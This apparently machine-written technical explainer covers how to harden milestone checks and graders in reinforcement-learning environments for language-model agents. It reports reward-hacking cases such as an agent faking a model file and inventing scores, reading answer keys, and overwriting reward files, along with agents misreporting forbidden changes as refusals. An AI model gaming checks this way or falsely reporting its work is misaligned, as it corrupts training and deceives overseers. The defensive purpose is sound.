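# Hardening milestone checks in agent training environments

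## What a milestone check is and how agents fake one

A milestone check is a test of whether an AI agent has reached an intermediate goal in a long task. It runs during or after the attempt and gives reward if the agent has reached the goal. Milestone checks are used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks repeatedly and an algorithm makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. The agents here are language models that can run shell commands, edit files and operate applications. People can't judge every attempt in a training run, so a program does it, and the agent learns whatever behaviour that program rewards.

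An episode is one attempt at a task. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and tools. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, is the program that runs the checks and issues the reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a typical sequence. Software generates a task from a fixed seed, and the agent reads a specification file. The agent then works for up to 15 minutes with a shell and a Python interpreter and leaves its results in an output folder, which a grader outside the sandbox reads. An artifact is anything the agent produces that a check may read as evidence of work, such as a file, log, report or message.

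Training environments reward milestones because models otherwise learn very little from long tasks. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and rewarded it only for finishing. Throughout training, 39–47% of episodes reached at least one milestone and then failed. These received the same zero reward as episodes that achieved nothing, and fewer than 27% of episodes finished. Their alternative, BEACON, uses a function that returns 1 when a step completes a subgoal, such as picking up or heating an object, and 0 otherwise. It then credits the actions that led up to each completed subgoal. On the longest chores, the success rate was 92.9% with the full method and 53.5% with rewards for completion alone. The milestones came straight from the game's feedback,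 which probably left little room for faking, but an agent has a good deal more room if it has a shell and can write to the evidence used to check its milestones.

A milestone check gives a false positive when it passes although the agent did not properly reach the milestone, and a false negative when it fails although the agent did. False negatives are common in coding tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites an annotation effort on the SWE-bench benchmark that flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that may reject valid solutions. False negatives waste honest work, but false positives are worse in training because the algorithm reinforces whatever behavior produced them. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a training run in which this happened. On search tasks where success required a single write action, the agent learned to fill its write calls with increasingly complex code.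 The language model used as a judge could not handle this code and passed the calls. Adding a style check stopped the behavior.

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the grader or the task setup instead of doing the intended work. It overlaps with false positives, but either can occur without the other. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task called for, and the tests passed, but they were in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. That pass was a false positive, though the agent hadn't hacked anything. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) has a separate label for episodes in which the agent found or tried an exploit but earned no reward from it, so those hacks produced no false positive. Training reinforces any shortcut that earns reward, whether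 or not the agent intended to exploit the check.

### A pipeline with an empty model file

Thaman describes an episode that serves as the running example here. The task is a five-step machine-learning pipeline: preprocess the data, select features, split the data, train a model, and evaluate it. An honest agent produces `model.pkl`, which contains the trained model, and `report.json`, which contains three scores. These are precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct), recall (the share of actual positives it finds), and F1 (which combines the two). The checker, `check_submission.py`, tests only whether `model.pkl` exists and whether `report.json` contains the three scores as decimal numbers.

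In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model, read the checker's source code and inferred that the checker never loads the submitted model file. It invented scores that were plausible for the data's class distribution, wrote them into `report.json`, and put an empty `model.pkl` next to it. The submission passed every automated check, and only a separate recomputation on data the agent could not see exposed the fake. In its reasoning trace, the model described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints" and did not suggest that it was getting around the check.

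Thaman was evaluating finished models, so nothing reinforced this fake. If the same checker were used in a training loop, the fake would take only a few commands and earn the same reward as running the whole pipeline. More generally, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a grader compresses many features of a piece of work into one score, so behaviours of very different worth fall into the same equivalence class, and optimization pushes the model towards the ones that take less work. For the pipeline, that class is every folder that holds three decimal numbers under the right names and a file called `model.pkl`, whether the agent trained an excellent model or none at all.

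It's easy to write such a checker without noticing. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to write training tasks in bulk, and requires each reward function to distinguish the untouched starting environment from a correctly completed one. The pipeline's checker would meet that requirement, since neither file exists at the start and both exist after honest work. The requirement doesn't cover a third environment, in which someone has faked the result. CUA-Gym has other safeguards, including a vote by language models on each task's hack risk. It also separates the agent that builds the completed environment from the agent that writes the reward, because a single agent doing both tends to write a reward that re-checks the steps it used to build the environment.

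Another weakness of the three scores is that they are the agent's own claims. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a preliminary draft by two independent researchers, Park and Choi (2026) ran an agent through 54 cycles of changing a product and assessing the change. The agent claimed an improvement every time, but the measured effect was zero or negative in 56% of the cycles. The pilot is small, but it doesn't take a large sample to show that a claim the agent always makes carries no information, whether or not the agent believes it.

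### Six kinds of fake

The technique that counters a fake depends on what the fake exploits. The table gives one example of each kind of fake for the pipeline. The empty model file and the report without a trained model come from the episode above; the others are hypothetical.

| Fake | How it works | In the pipeline | Technique that answers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artifact with no work behind it | A file has the right name and shape and no real content | An empty `model.pkl` | Re-run the output: load the model and score it |
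| Spoofed state | The environment looks as if the required change had happened | A status record set to "trained" by hand | Compare the environment before and after, side effects included |
| Tailoring to visible checks | The output works on inputs the agent has seen and fails on others | A "model" that looks up the public test rows | Hidden and randomized checks |
| Answers left within reach | The agent copies the expected result from a place it can read | Test labels read from the grader's folder | Hide the answers and isolate the grader that holds them |
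| Skipped upstream steps | A late result appears without the earlier work it depends on | A `report.json` with no trained model behind it | A random value that every step must carry forward, recomputation, several independent signals |
| Tampered grader | The agent alters the program or data that computes the reward | An edited `check_submission.py` | Isolate the grader and repair it under attack |

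These kinds of fake overlap. The pipeline fake, for example, is both an artifact produced without the work and a skipped step. Thaman classifies it as a skipped step.

The table's examples are hypothetical, but all four kinds occur in practice. Zeng and colleagues list attacks that beat early versions of their own graders. In a task that required removing outdated code, a configuration setting silenced the warnings that such code produces, and the check for outdated code passed (a spoofed state). In a task to speed up a cryptographic library, a cache returned stored outputs whenever the timing test repeated an input, which is a clear case of tailoring to the check. The measured speedup was 194 times, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. A C program read the expected outputs by their file path and passed 62 of 133 test cases. In one task, a background process overwrote the reward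 file with a 1.

Some kinds of hack are much easier to produce than others. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 successful hacks of command-line tasks by three frontier models. In 2,243 (about 62%), the submission passed the tests with no real logic inside, and in 1,071 the agent fabricated the expected output without computing it. The agent read the grader's source or answer keys in 529, and replaced or patched system programs in 428 (one hack can carry several labels). The models were prompted to look for ways past the grader, so the counts describe what is available to a model that tries and can't be used to estimate how often a model hacks unprompted. In Thaman's runs, where no prompt suggested cheating, skipping steps was the most common category, at 31% of exploits.

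### When a fake pays

Suppose a designer pays 0.2 for each of three milestones and 1 for completing the task. An honest agent reaches 1.5 milestones on average and completes the task 20% of the time. Its expected reward is

$$1.5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.5.$$

An agent that fakes all three milestones and never completes a task collects $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Faking earns more reward, even though completion is worth five times as much as any one milestone.

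With everything else fixed, faking earns less than honest work once the honest agent completes more than 30% of its attempts, or once the milestone reward drops below about 0.13. It also earns less if each fake passes its check less than five times in six, since $0.6 \times 5/6 = 0.5$. A check this mediocre isn't enough, though, because an agent can work honestly and fake only the milestones it would have missed. If faking takes no effort away from completing the task, this mixed agent collects $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$, and any fake with some chance of passing adds to its total. The incentive to fake is strongest early in training, when honest completion is rare.

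A higher expected reward easily becomes a learned habit. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, runs a group of episodes on the same task and subtracts the group's average reward from each episode's reward. It then makes the episodes above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If a group contains seven honest episodes and one that fakes all three milestones, there is about a one-in-five chance ($0.8^7 \approx 0.21$) that no honest episode completes the task. In such groups, the honest episodes average a reward of about 0.23, assuming that every completed episode passes all three milestones. The faked episode earns 0.6, so GRPO reinforces it more than any other episode in the group unless an honest one also reached all three milestones.

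### Paying milestones as differences of a potential

Intermediate rewards caused problems long before language models. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, describes a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of intermediate reward avoids this problem. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) restates their result and works out what it requires when episodes end.

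The designer chooses a potential, a function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number to every state $s$ of the environment. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, $\gamma = 1$. Each intermediate potential then enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and over an episode from $s_0$ to $s_N$ everything cancels except the two ends:

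$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \big(\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In the example, the potential is 0.2 times the number of milestones the grader has marked as passed, and it is reset to zero when the episode ends. It also starts at zero, so the milestone rewards sum to zero.

| Episode | Fixed payments | Payments as differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, completes the task | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 1 = 1 |
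| Honest, stops after one milestone | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Fakes three milestones, completes nothing | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0 |

The honest agent completes a fifth of its attempts, so its expected reward is now 0.2. The mixed agent's is also 0.2, so faking adds nothing to its reward. The full faker's expected reward is 0.

The result is attractive for milestone checks because the potential doesn't have to be right, and a check that accepts a fake is just a wrong potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ordering of policies (a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions) stays the same whatever the potential is, provided that it is zero in every final state. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), potential-based shaping is also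 the only way of adding reward to individual transitions, apart from rescaling the reward, that preserves the best policies without further assumptions about the environment or its rewards.

The faker loses its gain only because the potential is set to zero at the end of the episode. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent keeps the potential on arrival, the worthless state becomes the better choice for any discount factor above 10/99. In the milestone example, leaving out the last −0.6 restores the fixed payments exactly, so the faker keeps its 0.6. The potential must be zero however the episode ends, so an agent that runs into the time limit must also lose its milestone payments.

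The theorem covers only which policy is best, not how learning reaches it, so it guarantees less than the table may suggest. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner that gets no such rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates of future reward. When the checks are faked, the learner therefore starts out as if a state with three passed checks were worth 0.6 and has to learn otherwise from experience. Until then, it may well keep returning to that state. The choice of potential still affects how long learning takes, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

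If GRPO trains a language-model agent by comparing only the total reward of whole episodes, the milestone rewards cancel before the algorithm can use them. An honest episode that got halfway then earns zero, like one that got nowhere, and all the waste that Wang, Yan and colleagues measured returns. BEACON avoids this waste by crediting each completed segment separately, but it never takes that credit back, so a fake that passed its milestone function would keep its reward. Potential-based rewards help only a learner that assigns credit step by step, and that learner has to go through the period in which fakes look good.

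A cruder rule is to reward intermediate steps only when the final result is correct. *OpenReward* (2025) uses this rule to train a model that judges long answers with the help of tools. The model gets the reward for using tools only if its final judgment is right. It searched too much when that reward was unconditional, and lazily when only the outcome was rewarded. In the milestone example, the rule would give the honest agent $0.2 \times 1.6 = 0.32$ and the faker nothing. It too gives no reward for honest partial progress.

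Both rules depend on the final check. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that every additional reward component creates a new opportunity for exploits and that sparse rewards are harder to hack. That is a reason to have few checks, but one weak check is enough for a fake to succeed, as in the pipeline episode, where the fake passed the submission checker itself. If that checker decides completion, the agent with the empty model file receives the full 1 every time under potential-based rewards, while the honest agent's expected reward is still 0.2.

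## Checking what changed in the environment, including side effects

An agent that deleted the raw data while doing the task would still pass the pipeline's checker, which examines only the two output files. A stricter check takes snapshots of the environment before and after the agent's work and computes a state diff, the list of records or files added, removed or changed between them.

A grader can check a state diff against a postcondition, which is what the task requires to change, and a frame condition, which is that nothing else changes. If the task is to refund one order, the postcondition is that this order now has the status "refunded", and the frame condition is that every other order stays as it was. Frame conditions are easy to forget because a task description rarely mentions the thousands of things that should stay the same. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes described the difficulty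 of specifying them, which they called the frame problem.

### From two snapshots to a verdict

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use state diffs to grade agents on 224 office tasks. The agents work in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, which respond to requests as the real services do and keep their data in a database. Users, messages and files are rows in its tables. A check has five steps:

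1. The sandbox fills a fresh database from a template, so that every attempt starts from the same state, and saves a snapshot of the tables.
2. The agent sends requests to the service until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit of 40 turns or eight minutes.
3. The sandbox saves a second snapshot.
4. A program compares the two. Rows found only in the second snapshot are additions, rows found only in the first are deletions, and rows with the same identifier but different values are updates.
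5. The grader tests the diff against the task's assertions and looks for changes that no assertion explains.

An assertion gives the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields, and the expected number of matching rows. The task also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Suppose a milestone is to request 24 dollars from a coworker called Dana. In Agent-Diff's format, with invented table and field names, it looks like this:

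```
assertions:
  - diff_type: added
    entity: payment_requests
    where: {receiver: dana, amount: 24}
    expected_count: 1
  - diff_type: added
    entity: notifications
    where: {receiver: dana, kind: payment_request}
    expected_count: 1
ignore: [created_at, updated_at]
```

The notification needs an assertion of its own because Agent-Diff applies a closed-world rule: every change in the diff must either match an assertion or affect only ignored fields. Any other change brings the score for the whole task to zero. The score is

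$$s = c \sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{sat}(a),$$

where $A$ is the set of assertions and $\mathrm{sat}(a)$ is 1 if the diff satisfies assertion $a$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $c$ is 1 if the assertions and the ignored fields account for the whole diff, and 0 if they don't.

An agent that sends Dana one request scores 2. If it also sends Lee a request, both assertions still hold, but nothing accounts for Lee's request, so $c = 0$ and the score is 0. If it sends Dana two requests, the counts are wrong and the assertions fail. An agent that only reports having sent the request leaves an empty diff and scores 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 made this kind of unfounded report on a task about collecting files in a Box hub. It called the wrong part of Box's interface, got nothing useful back, announced that it had finished, and failed the task.

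Each satisfied assertion adds a point, so the formula rewards partial progress much as milestone rewards do, but a single side effect cancels all the points. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) use a stricter reward in ThinkingBox, a sandbox for business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. They multiply the results of all the checks, so an agent gets 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. They use this reward for both training and evaluation. Pysklo and colleagues compared nine existing models without training any, so their results don't show whether the closed-world rule changes what agents learn.

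### Auditing graders with altered correct runs

Graders in common use can be much better at checking that the required changes happened (postconditions) than at checking that nothing else changed (frame conditions). In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the graders of two benchmarks. Researchers also use these graders' verdicts as training rewards. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as a payment service and a music player, which agents operate through programming interfaces. WorkArena has browser tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for business records and forms.

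Abrich adapted mutation testing, in which a tester plants faults in a program to find out whether its test suite catches them. Abrich edited each benchmark's reference solutions by hand to find out whether the grader would catch the changes. Some edits left work missing or wrong: the run reported success without writing anything, dropped its last write, changed one value, or left a form unsubmitted. Other edits completed the task but added an unrequested action, such as repeating the last write in AppWorld or filling in an extra form field in WorkArena.

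An edited run can pass without revealing a loophole, because the edit may be harmless. Liking a song a second time, for example, added no write to AppWorld's database. Abrich inspected the resulting state independently of the grader. In AppWorld, a program compared the number of writes to each table with the number in the correct run. For the extra form fields in WorkArena, the program read the saved record through ServiceNow's data interface. A pass counted as a confirmed false positive only if this check showed that the run had the wrong effect.

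| Planted edit | AppWorld | WorkArena, grader called once after submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing or wrong work | Rejected 168 of 168 runs | Rejected 84 of 93 runs; the other 9 edits were harmless |
| Unrequested change | Rejected 9 of 48 runs; passed 33 with no additional write and 6 confirmed false positives | Passed 36 of 36 runs, all confirmed false positives |

The six confirmed false positives in AppWorld were duplicate writes in two task templates, each with three variants. In one template, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests and the edited run sends four, two of them to the same person. AppWorld's tests store the new requests in a dictionary with one entry per receiver, so the duplicate doesn't add an entry, and no test counts the requests. The other template asks the agent to add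 songs to a queue. Its tests compare the songs as sets, which also ignore duplicates. None of the planted omissions or wrong values produced a confirmed false positive.

Abrich repaired the tests by adding one assertion per template. The assertions required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money, and required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed, including one that had started playing music, which the task didn't ask for. A count assertion covers only one kind of extra change. A closed-world rule would also have caught the playback, provided the snapshots included the player's state.

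In WorkArena's frame check, a script in the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, and the grader gives no reward if it finds the flag. However, submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. The 36 passes cover 12 extra fields on two kinds of form, with three runs per field. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result, because the serial numbers on one form changed between copies of the task or because the browser couldn't fill in the field.

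Abrich also ran the grader after every field entry, using each of the 12 fields once as the first extra entry and once as the last. The grader caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first and all 4 that filled a drop-down menu last, but it gave full reward to all 8 runs that filled a text field or a link to another record last. This is probably because a browser registers a change to a drop-down menu immediately, but registers a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. For the last field, the cursor leaves when the agent clicks "submit", just before the page and its flag disappear. A repaired grader that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

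Isolating the grader, a defence against tampering covered in a later section, would not have helped with the duplicate payment request. The agent makes an ordinary request to the payment app and never touches the grader, so even a perfectly protected grader would run the same tests on the same database and pass the run. An audit that looks for exploits by checking for higher scores would also miss the duplicate, because the run gets the same score as a correct one.

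For the same reason, the duplicate is a different training problem from the empty model file. Three published reinforcement learning methods train on the set of AppWorld tasks that includes the work dinner, and their reward formulas would give the duplicate full reward. This doesn't push an agent towards sending duplicates, but it doesn't correct an agent that already sends them, for instance because it retries when it can't tell whether a request went through. In 29 of 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, the agent repeated the identical call, and in 6 of those 29 the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, some because the test for their task did count requests, so none earned an undeserved pass.

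The audit can't show how common these loopholes are. Abrich wrote every edit by hand after reading the graders' source code, so the contrast between omissions and extra changes partly reflects where Abrich looked. Variants of the same template nearly always get the same verdict, so the six duplicates are closer to two findings than to six. Abrich also runs a company that develops tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect. A preprint by Sun, which Abrich cites, provides independent support. Sun altered the final states of tasks in three benchmarks, and the graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the task.

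### Damage outside the goal field

The same gap appears in runs that nobody edited. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company system. For every run, a program that used no language model compared the complete final database with the initial one. It counted irreversible changes outside the task's scope as damage. Irreversible changes include deletions and changes that bypass a required approval, because resetting the record afterwards doesn't supply the approval.

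In the main task, an agent must not go ahead with a change to a company system until an advisory board approves it. Three models that had no contact with the test setup before the main experiment caused damage in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of the 20, the agent left the change's status alone and edited something else, such as the change's description, closing notes or implementation plan, or a work note on an incident. EnterpriseOps-Gym's own grader scored all 18 as successes because its database queries check only the statuses of the incident and the change, so edits to other columns don't affect the result.

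The figure of 18 in 20 is at the high end. The grader passed 19 of 39 damaging runs across all the models in Khurdi's reported results for this task, and 21 of 58 across all the data Khurdi released. In all of these runs, the grader passed every damaging run that left the status of the change untouched and failed every one that altered it.

The agents' own accounts are a poor substitute for the missing check. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but said it had refused. A judge that read only the transcript would have recorded 12 safe refusals. This behaviour was largely confined to that model. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), a separate study of agents with database access, found that the agent left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of damaging trials, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could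 report.

Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage and decided which changes counted as damage, including mild ones such as an edited work note, so the study can't be used to estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary work. Damage was irregular. No model damaged the same task in every run, and the highest rate was 12 in 16. On the approval task, gpt-oss-120b caused damage in 12 of 32 runs, so a GRPO group of eight episodes would contain three damaging ones on average. If the grader passes all eight, they receive the same reward, which gives the algorithm no signal to make damage rarer.

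### Writing state checks by the thousand

Reinforcement learning needs far more tasks than people can write checks for, so developers use language models to write both the tasks and the checks. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called Agent World Model, which produced 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. It starts with a scenario, such as an online shop. A language model writes ten tasks for the scenario, then a database that makes the tasks possible, sample data, and the tools through which the agent reads and changes the data. Finally, for each task, the model writes code that compares the database before and after the agent's work and extracts signs of success or failure. This last step accounts for about $2 of the $57 that the pipeline costs per 100 samples.

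A language-model judge reads the code's output and the record of the agent's actions, then makes the final decision on whether the agent completed the task, completed part of it, made an error, or ran into an error in the environment. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that rigid code would misjudge agents because synthetic environments have faults, such as incomplete updates and timeouts.

That's a real problem, but using a judge brings back a weakness that code doesn't have, because an agent can influence the judge through what it writes, as happened in the Gaia2 training run. Judges are also bad at noticing side effects. In a benchmark Abrich cites, GPT-5.5 had the highest recall for side effects of any judge, but it identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs with harmful side effects. It seems safer to let the judge excuse an agent for an environment error but have the code reject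 any episode with an unexplained change, regardless of the judge's verdict.

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that span several services, such as reserving a restaurant at a time and place that fit a flight and a hotel. The system plans and executes a reference sequence of actions for each task. It derives the check's rules from the task's objective and takes the expected values from the results of that execution. It then tests the rules on cases they should reject. Finally, it resets the environments, replays the reference actions, and lets an agent attempt the task five times. The task stays in the training set if the replay passes and at least two of the five attempts succeed.

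Yu and colleagues name omitted operations and incorrect values as the cases to reject. AppWorld's and WorkArena's graders already handled those errors well in Abrich's audit. Rules that ignored every extra change would pass these tests. They would also pass the test with five attempts, which removes tasks whose checks are too strict, because a check that is too lenient only makes it easier to get two successes.

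A pipeline that has a reference solution could easily generate the missing cases by adding one unrequested write to that solution, such as a repeat of the last action or an edit to an unrelated record. It would also need to check the resulting state independently, since 33 of the 48 repeats in AppWorld added no write.

### Evidence that the agent can write

State diffs work best when the task asks for the record itself. In Agent-Diff's copy of Slack, a message is a row in the database, and the agent can add that row only by sending the message. A diff is much weaker evidence when the state only describes work done elsewhere. If an agent set the pipeline's status record to "trained" by hand, the diff would contain exactly the change the milestone requires.

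The check may also collect its evidence with programs on the agent's own machine. One command-line task asked for a virtual display, which is a screen held in memory that lets graphical programs run without a monitor. The task's check passed with fake packages, a fake process or a fake binary. An agent with administrator rights can edit the files that list installed packages, give a process almost any name, and replace the program at the path the check calls.

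Comparing snapshots doesn't catch a fake package, because it appears in the package list just as a real one would. Drawing an image on the display and reading it back helps more, because it tests whether the display works. Taking the snapshot from outside the machine, with tools the agent can't replace, also helps.

### Milestones reached and then undone

Unlike a final check, a state check during an episode needs a rule for what happens to the reward if the agent later undoes the milestone. Suppose the milestone is to give a colleague write access to a calendar, and the reward is 0.2. The table compares four possible rules.

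| Rule | Access granted and kept | Granted, then revoked | Granted and revoked five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay whenever the check newly passes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Pay the first time only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pay at the end if the check still passes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay when the check passes, take it back when it fails | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding every new pass lets an agent earn as much by granting and revoking access five times as by completing a task worth 1. Rewarding the milestone only once limits the amount to 0.2, but the agent keeps it even if its work is gone by the end. Checking again at the end removes that reward but delays the signal milestones are meant to provide. Taking the reward back when the check fails keeps the early signal and gives the same total reward as checking at the end. This is the difference-based reward from the previous section, without the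 reset to zero when the episode ends. It requires running the grader repeatedly, and it still rewards a faked result that stays in place.

Re-checking isn't right for every milestone, because honest work sometimes undoes an earlier step. A support ticket may have to be "pending" before it is "closed", and an agent may reasonably delete temporary data files once it has trained its model. The environment can reward milestones like these once, when the agent reaches them, and re-check only results that have to last. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, re-test earlier steps of their coding tasks at later steps.

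Side effects can disappear in the same way. An agent that posts a message and then deletes it may leave the same two snapshots as an agent that did nothing, even though people may have read the message. Similarly, in Khurdi's approval task, an agent that pushes a change through and then resets its status has still acted without approval. To catch such episodes, a check needs a history of changes as well as the final state. AppWorld's write counters would work here because they increase with every row that a write adds, updates or removes, so they count both an addition and its deletion.

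### Legitimate changes that a diff rejects

A strict frame condition causes false negatives when honest work has effects that the designer didn't list. In the payment example, if the designer forgot to list the notification, every honest agent would score zero. If creating a calendar automatically adds a row for its owner to the permissions table, that row needs an assertion too.

Ignoring more fields makes such errors rarer but gives agents more room to make unwanted changes. Kaya and colleagues used a more precise check for the records that their agents were supposed to leave alone. They identified each record by a hash (a short fingerprint) of its original fields, so a task that legitimately added a new field to every record didn't count as altering the protected ones. Their measure of attempted damage was worse, because it missed some kinds of update and counted writes that the tasks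 had asked for.

Many tasks also have several correct final states. One Agent-Diff task asks the agent to schedule a telescope session on Saturday evening when a colleague is free. If the colleague is free for several hours, comparing the result with one expected database would reject most of the correct answers. An assertion can accept a range of times, but only if the designer thought to allow one.

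An agent may reasonably start a later step before it finishes an earlier one, and a closed-world rule that allows only the current milestone's changes would penalize this. The frame condition should instead allow every change that the whole task permits, and each milestone should have its own postcondition.

To find these errors before training, a designer can run a variety of honest solutions through the check and measure the benign solve rate, the share of honest attempts that the grader accepts. A single reference solution shows only that the check accepts one way of doing the task. Abrich's 13 earlier agent runs went only a little further, because 12 of them made the same change as the reference solution.

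Abrich suggests that designers could subtract a penalty for unexplained changes instead of setting the reward to zero. They would then have to decide how bad each change is, which can be difficult. One run received a "low" rating on Khurdi's severity scale even though the agent had reassigned 189 cases unrelated to its task, because the scale uses the most severe single change and ignores how many there are.

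### Requirements that leave no trace

Some required actions don't change the state. In one Agent-Diff task, the agent must read a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis and add the tag "Latin_America" if the file mentions Argentina. An agent that adds the tag without opening the file produces the same diff as one that reads it first. Reading is part of 55% of Agent-Diff's tasks, and a state check can test it only through later changes that depend on what the agent read. A better version of this task would require a tag that the agent can't guess from the file's title.

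A database check can also miss errors in what the agent tells the user. In 30 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, Li and colleagues grade the final reply as well as the state, because the agent has to disclose certain facts, keep others confidential, or describe its actions accurately. An agent that processes a refund correctly but reveals another customer's details in its reply would pass a check of the database alone.

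Training a model is a requirement of this kind too. In the pipeline, the diff after the fake lists only the additions of `model.pkl` and `report.json`, so it satisfies a closed-world rule that expects these two files. An assertion that the model file is not empty would catch this fake, but the agent could fill the file with random bytes. Only loading the file and using it can show whether it contains a model.

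## Re-running the agent's output instead of trusting its report

Functional re-execution means that the grader itself runs the agent's output. It rebuilds the program from source, loads the model, or executes the script, then measures the result. It treats any numbers the agent supplied as claims to check against its own measurements.

An agent's report that it finished a step is weak evidence that the step is correct. Zeng and colleagues compared agents' final reports with the grader's verdicts on long coding tasks. When an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no shortcoming, the step failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. The failure rate after such a report was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7.

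### Loading the model and scoring it

In the pipeline example, a grader that tries to load `model.pkl` rejects the empty file immediately, and a file of random bytes fails too. If the file does contain a model, the grader can score it. With invented thresholds, the check looks like this:

```
model  = load("model.pkl")
claims = read("report.json")
own    = evaluate(model, agent_test_rows)
hidden = evaluate(model, grader_rows)

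accurate = all(abs(own[k] - claims[k]) <= 0.001
               for k in ["precision", "recall", "f1"])
good     = hidden["f1"] >= 0.70
passed   = accurate and good
```

The first condition compares the report with the grader's own scores, and the second tests the model. With only the first condition, a worthless model would pass as long as the agent reported its scores accurately. If 20% of the rows are positive, a model that always answers "positive" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. An agent can write that model in one line and truthfully report those scores.

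Thaman checks the evaluation step of this pipeline with a single comparison. The grader recomputes the metrics on data the agent can't see, and the reported values must match within a tolerance. That tolerance must allow for the difference between two samples. Suppose the true recall is 0.80, and the agent and the grader each measure it on separate samples of 200 positive rows. Each measurement has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200} \approx 0.028$, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.01, the grader would reject about four honest reports in five. If the grader instead recomputes the metrics on the agent's own test rows, there is no sampling difference, and the tolerance can be very tight.

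Neither condition proves that the agent trained anything, since a hand-written rule might also reach an F1 of 0.70. For the training step, Thaman's grader checks the model's class and requires deterministic training. With the data, settings and random seed fixed, a grader could also repeat the training and compare the two models. This would test how the model was produced as well as the model itself, but it would take as much computation as an honest training run.

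### Chained recomputation

A forged file from an early step may have the right format and go unnoticed if the grader looks only at the final result. Chained recomputation checks that each file follows from the one before it. Let $y_0$ be the raw data, of which the grader has its own copy. Let $f_i$ be the computation that step $i$ requires, and $y_i$ the file the agent submits for that step. The step passes if

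$$H(y_i) = H\big(f_i(y_{i-1})\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash. If every step passes, every file is the one an honest run would have produced: $y_1$ follows from the true raw data, $y_2$ follows from the true $y_1$, and so on. (This assumes that each $f_i$ is deterministic and that no two different files share a hash.)

In Thaman's chained tasks, the grader recomputes hashes over the upstream outputs when it grades the next step, so a forged intermediate file fails there. One chain asks the agent to find an unusual time window in a service log, extract the identifiers of certain requests in that window, and match them to their full records. The grader checks, among other things, that the identifiers fall inside the window. That check alone would only test whether the two files agree, so an agent could pass it by inventing a window and choosing identifiers to fit. Recomputing the window from the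 log prevents this.

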